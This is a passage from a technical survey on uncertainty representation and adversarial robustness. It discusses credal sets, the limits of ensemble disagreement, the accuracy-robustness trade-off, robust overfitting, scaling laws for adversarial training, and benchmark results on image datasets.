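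Chenreddy and Delage tested the sets on two small decision problems and two standard control tasks. In the table, a score of 0 matches the return of a random policy and 100 matches that of a reference policy. Scores are averaged over records from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking decision-makers. The ellipsoid is fitted to the networks' estimates and covers 90% of them.

| Task | Smallest record: box | Hull | Ellipsoid | Largest record: box | Hull | Ellipsoid |
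|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The ellipsoid did best on every small record, though by only three points on CartPole. With ample data, the methods differed little, as expected if the sets represent ignorance that data can reduce. On RiverSwim's smallest record, an ellipsoid covering all the estimates scored 55 instead of 60, probably because a few extreme networks made it too pessimistic. A single network that generates the ellipsoid directly also scored 97 on LunarLander's smallest record, with much less computation than an ensemble.

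### The case for epistemic AI

In *Position*, a 2025 paper on what they call epistemic artificial intelligence, Shireen Manchingal and Fabio Cuzzolin argue that machine-learning models in general should start from complete ignorance and use data only to reduce it. The models should output a set of distributions, or a similar object, that stays wide where evidence is lacking. In a self-driving car, a wide set could make the planning software more cautious, though the set itself would not select an action.

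The main argument for credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, is that a single distribution cannot express ignorance. Suppose a gambler has watched one roulette wheel for 10,000 spins and seen red about as often as black, but knows nothing about a second wheel. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives them equal probability on both wheels. A credal set would contain a narrow range of probabilities for red on the first wheel and a wide range on the second.

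*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops a network that produces such sets without an ensemble, by assigning belief to groups of classes as well as single ones. If it assigns 0.5 to damage, 0.1 to no damage and 0.4 to "either", the probability of damage lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Ten classes can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the method selects a few useful groups before training.

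A Bayesian can reply that the two roulette wheels have the same average chance of red but different distributions over that chance, narrow for the first wheel and wide for the second. Manchingal and Cuzzolin accept that hierarchical Bayesian models can represent this difference, so their argument is strongest against systems that report only the average. They also cite experiments in which set-based methods beat Bayesian and ensemble methods. However, Cuzzolin also co-wrote the comparison of the two descriptions built from the same networks, which found that neither was better in general.

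### When agreement is not knowledge

A more serious objection is that the spread between models may have little to do with ignorance. Young tested this with a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, in which the label at input 1 matches the bit 90% of the time. In an ensemble that represented this ignorance, half the members would predict 10% and half 90%. But a prediction of 50% has the lowest expected loss, so training moves every network towards it. The disagreement between eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. A credal set built from these networks would be very narrow, as for patient C, although the true probability is either 10% or 90%.

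Ensemble members can also disagree too much. For linear models with more parameters than training examples, Young proves that the variance of the ensemble's predictions is proportional to the square of the size of the random starting weights, so doubling those weights quadruples the apparent uncertainty even when the data stay the same.

The CreDRO paper makes the same criticism of disagreement that comes only from random starting values. CreDRO adds a second source of disagreement by reweighting examples, but reweighting examples at input 0 gives no information about a bit that affects only input 1.

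Evidential networks avoid ensembles by outputting a distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass, but they have problems too. Wang, Faza and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Mira Juergens and colleagues compared these distributions with how much predictions vary across redrawn training sets. The two gave substantially different confidence bounds. Manchingal and Cuzzolin add that many evidential training losses do not ensure that epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate.

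Ordinary checks may not reveal such failures. In Young's example, a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated because the label is 1 half the time across many hidden bits. Manchingal and Cuzzolin acknowledge that most set-based methods do not guarantee how often their sets contain the truth. Conformal calibration can provide this guarantee, but not for unfamiliar inputs, where admitting ignorance matters most.

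## How much accuracy worst-case fitting costs

Worst-case fitting cannot reduce the training loss below that of the nominal model, which already has the lowest possible loss on the recorded data. It can raise or lower accuracy on new data, because part of the nominal model's low training loss may come from fitting quirks that new data do not share. Linear programs such as those in NETLIB have no new data to predict, so protecting them against uncertainty can only worsen the nominal objective or leave it unchanged.

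### Seventy-five datasets

In *Robust Classification*, the paper that capped the number of wrong labels the fit guards against, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues measured how worst-case fitting affects test accuracy. On 75 datasets from a public repository, they compared nominal support vector machines, logistic regressions and decision trees with robust versions. The support vector machine that was robust to errors in both features and labels beat the nominal one on 39 datasets, lost on 20 and tied on 16. If the two were equally good, the 59 untied datasets would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time.

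The gains were largest on datasets with many features and low nominal accuracy. A model without a penalty tends to overfit under these conditions, and the nominal support vector machine had no penalty. Robustness to feature errors adds a penalty on the size of the weights, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the uncertainty set from the benefit of regularisation in general.

Robust support vector machines beat regularised ones on 26 datasets and lost on 35. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time if the two methods were equally good, so the result doesn't show that ordinary regularisation is better. But it also gives no sign that the robust version usually improves on it.

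The paper's averages look more favourable, but they are inconsistent. The introduction gives gains of 2.1 and 1.2 percentage points over regularised models, while the results table gives 0.5 ± 1.1 and 1.9 ± 1.6. In the table, the smaller gain is well within its margin of error and the larger one is barely outside. A few large improvements can also produce an average gain even if accuracy falls on more datasets than it rises on.

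### Why a small radius can help

By the earlier formula for ridge regression with one feature, the same protection can reduce or increase error. With a true weight of 0.5 and label noise of standard deviation 1, the expected squared errors from fitting the weight are as follows.

| Training examples | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.117 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0073 | 0.111 |

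Shrinking the fitted weight a little reduces the error when there are only 20 examples, because the weight is so uncertain. With 2,000 examples the weight is already nearly right, and the same shrinkage makes the error about 15 times as large. A large penalty increases the error in both cases. The radius in a robust linear model shrinks the weights in much the same way, so a small radius is most likely to help when data are scarce.

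*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in neural networks. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The gain shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. With all the training data, clean accuracy declined as the radius grew.

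Their explanation is that the altered images act as extra training data. A slightly altered 7 is still a 7, and a network that has seen only a few digits may not have learned this. A network with plenty of examples has less to gain, and still has to give up whatever useful details the perturbations can erase. The gain was smaller on photographs than on digits. (The fine-tuned language models in *Small Data, Big Noise* also gained most when data were scarce.)

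The effect on accuracy also depends on the type of network. *RobustART* (2021) used a radius of 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Worst-case fitting at this radius raised the clean accuracy of transformers, which compare patches from all over an image, but lowered that of convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters.

### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

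More data cannot always remove the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even if the modeller knows the true distribution. The problem has one strong feature and many weak ones, like Tramèr and Boneh's example of conflicting norms. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.

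Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 on the label's side of zero. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, measured toward the label's side. A model that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time, and ordinary training will rely on the average.

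Suppose an opponent can move every feature by 0.06, which is twice the mean of each weak feature. The opponent can then shift the average of the weak features to 0.03 on the wrong side, but can't reverse the strong feature. Under this attack, the model is right only 0.13% of the time.

| Radius of the attack | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
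| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

If the model can use either the average or the strong feature, but not both, worst-case fitting does not reduce clean accuracy up to a radius of about 0.014. Beyond that, the strong feature works better under attack, and switching to it lowers clean accuracy from 99.87% to 95%.

Combining the features does not avoid the conflict at a radius of 0.06. Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 but weak features that point to −1. Without an attack, these come mainly from the 5% of examples labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The attack produces the same kind of input from the 95% of examples labelled +1 whose strong feature is right. The model has to give both the same answer, so each percentage point of error it avoids on clean data can lower its accuracy under attack by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a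 model with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 76% for a model with 96% clean accuracy and 19% for one with 99%.

An ordinary linear classifier for MNIST gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the more strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker pixels back raised its accuracy and made it less robust, as the example predicts.

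### Whether real images allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the example depends on overlapping classes. Normally distributed features can take any value, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. To find out whether this is true of images, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class.

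| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance to another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

A robust classifier needs a gap between classes of twice the radius, because images from both classes can move towards each other. All four datasets have this gap, except for a few duplicated or very noisy training images.

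If possible images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there exists a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A photograph of a cat shifted by less than r is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

However, the measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier depends on every image that each class could contain, and a dataset holds only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole population.

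Distance in this norm is also weak evidence of whether a class can be learned. Two different photographs almost always differ substantially in at least one of their 3,072 colour values. If the labels of CIFAR-10 were shuffled at random, most photographs would still be far from the nearest one with a different label. The same construction would give a robust classifier for the shuffled labels, although nobody could learn to predict such labels for new photographs. Separation therefore removes one argument that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that training can find a classifier that avoids it.

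Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, and their experiments give this some support. They trained their robust networks with TRADES, the weighted-sum method. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary: clean | TRADES: clean | TRADES: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small | 99.20% | 97.54% | 93.68% |
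| MNIST | large | 99.51% | 99.59% | 98.73% |
| SVHN | without dropout | 95.85% | 91.83% | 58.12% |
| SVHN | with dropout | 96.66% | 93.46% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | without dropout | 93.81% | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | with dropout | 93.87% | 84.69% | 52.32% |

On MNIST, robust training lowered the small network's clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points but did not lower the large network's, so part of the drop can come from a model that is too small. On CIFAR-10, the robust network without dropout was large enough to classify 98.93% of its unaltered training images correctly, but it lost accuracy because it generalized poorly to new images. Dropout narrowed the difference between training and test accuracy under attack from 43 to 26 points, but clean accuracy stayed 9 points below that of the ordinary network.

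In linear classifiers, by contrast, limiting how fast the score can change widens the margin between the classes and tends to improve predictions on new data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that robust classifiers that generalise exist but are hard to learn.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse on attacked test images if training continues for long enough. The error on these images is lowest soon after the first cut in the size of the training steps, then rises while the error on attacked training images keeps falling. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues after they fit the training set. The table gives the share of attacked test images that the adversarially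 trained networks misclassified.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, using held-out images to decide when. With early stopping, plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% for TRADES, which had seemed a substantial advance. The TRADES result also relied on an early checkpoint, and the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let training finish. The 43.2% and 43.4% figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test set.

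Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights and several ways of varying the training images. With training run to the end, none of these did better than early stopping, and changing the size of the network did not prevent the overfitting. Adding unlabelled images was the only method that could improve on early stopping, although its results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

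Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that infinitely many networks can fit every attacked training image and still predict well under attack, provided that the classes are well separated, the data are good enough and the radius is suitable. They also conclude that some gap between robust performance on training data and on new data is inevitable. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that ordinary adversarial training will find one.

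### Why robustness needs more data

A model can learn enough from a few examples to be accurate on clean data, but not enough to stay accurate under attack. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label. A positive value suggests the label +1 for some features and −1 for others. The model has to learn which from the training examples, so it gives each feature a weight of +1 or −1 to match the label that positive values suggested there.

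With ten training examples, the model gets about 62% of these signs right. A typical new example then scores 248 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 100, so clean accuracy is 99.3%. An attack that moves every feature by 0.05 lowers the score by 500, so robust accuracy is only 0.6%. With 100 examples, the model gets 84% of the signs right and the typical score is 683. The same attack lowers that score to 183, so robust accuracy is 96.6%.

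Clean accuracy was already near its maximum with ten training examples, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the model needed more. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues published a case like this in 2018, and many later methods use synthetic images in place of the missing data.

The quality of those images matters as much as their number. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design trained on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10. The one trained on 100 million images from 2021 has a clean accuracy of 87.50% and a robust accuracy of 63.38%. The one trained on 20 million images from a better generator has a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%. Some of the difference may come from other changes in training.

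Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both, and it is smaller when the synthetic images are more realistic.

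According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate for the best images. Earlier record-holders used networks too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters, sized using the formula, beat a previous record-holder with 267 million by about one point under AutoAttack, with the same amount of training computation. A larger network trained with 300 million different synthetic images reached 73.71%.

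The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Part of the reason seems to be that the attacks change what some pictures show. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. With help from GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer recognisably showed the labelled object, and some of these clearly showed something else.

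If people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from one team are too few to settle the figure, and the attack targeted the network, not them. Still, the result complicates the argument from separation. A classifier trained on every possible image of a horse could label an altered photograph "horse" when people now see a deer in it, but it is doubtful that this label should count as correct. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

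### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

The next table shows selected results from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy measured under any recorded attack. The leading entries on both lists date from 2023 and 2024.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
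| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | accurate and robust networks combined | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | highest robust accuracy | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | accurate and robust networks combined | 85.21% | 38.72% |

On CIFAR-10, the best robust network is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, but the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The gap is about 6 points when the robust network is compared with the best clean accuracy of any model, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 100%. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network on the RobustBench list is 12 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network that Foret and colleagues trained with SAM, which reached 87.2%.

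Combining the outputs of two networks recovers much of the clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the combined model in the table gains 10 points on clean images and loses 4 under attack, but every prediction requires running both networks.

Attacks adapted to a particular model may still lower some of the robust accuracy figures. The MeanSparse method scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the standard AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted attack.

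*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) allows a closer comparison because it trained the same three transformers on ImageNet with both ordinary and adversarial training. With ordinary training, their clean accuracy was between 80.36% and 82.65%. Adversarial training lowered it by about 10 points and gave the largest transformer a robust accuracy of 47.60%.

For a fixed network and training set, stronger protection usually reduces clean accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports this drop on CIFAR-10 for two network sizes as protection was increased in steps. However, both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose between 2018 and 2024, with robust accuracy rising by almost 30 points. Much of the early loss of clean accuracy therefore came from the methods, networks and data of the time. It is still unclear whether the rest of the loss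 will also disappear, especially on datasets with more classes.

How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on how common attacks are. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and all mistakes are equally harmful. The 2018 network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 15% of inputs come from an attacker. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the threshold is 1.5%, or 8% if the alternative is an ordinary model with perfect clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues expect altered street signs to be far rarer than this for a self-driving car, and warn that designers may prefer the more accurate model. A mistake chosen by an attacker may be much more harmful than an ordinary one, which would lower the threshold.

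### Computing cost

Robustness adds little computation to a linear model when the robust counterpart is another convex problem of similar size. For a network, the attack that finds the most damaging perturbations has to run again on every batch of images, because those perturbations change with the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this added computation as the main difficulty in applying adversarial training to larger models and datasets.

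The larger networks and datasets multiply the computation further. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their method of estimation, training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion words or parts of words takes about 4 × 10²² operations, only around 40 times as many.

By one estimate, a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human accuracy under attack with current methods, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest network in the study, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that further progress will have to come from better methods rather than scale alone.

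According to the fitted formula, a network half the recommended size can reach the same loss if it trains on more images, which takes only about 10% more training computation. The smaller network then needs less computation for every prediction.

### Uneven losses across classes

The same drop in average accuracy can be spread evenly across classes or concentrated in a few. If clean accuracy falls by 8 percentage points over ten equally common classes, it may have fallen by 8 points in every class, or by 2 points in eight classes and 32 points in the other two. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies that found large differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training.

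The example with strong and weak features suggests why robust training reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. A network can recognise some classes from strong features that survive the attack, such as the outline of a ship. If it can distinguish two other classes, perhaps cats and dogs, only by fine texture, robust training stops it from using most of that information, so most of the drop in accuracy occurs in those classes.

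One remedy is to give more weight to the classes that lose accuracy, though the survey cites a study in which adjusting the weights during training reduced overall performance. Group DRO similarly gives up some average accuracy to improve worst-group accuracy. Rare classes need particular attention because even complete failure on one of them barely changes overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that robust training should have the stricter goal of preserving accuracy on each class.
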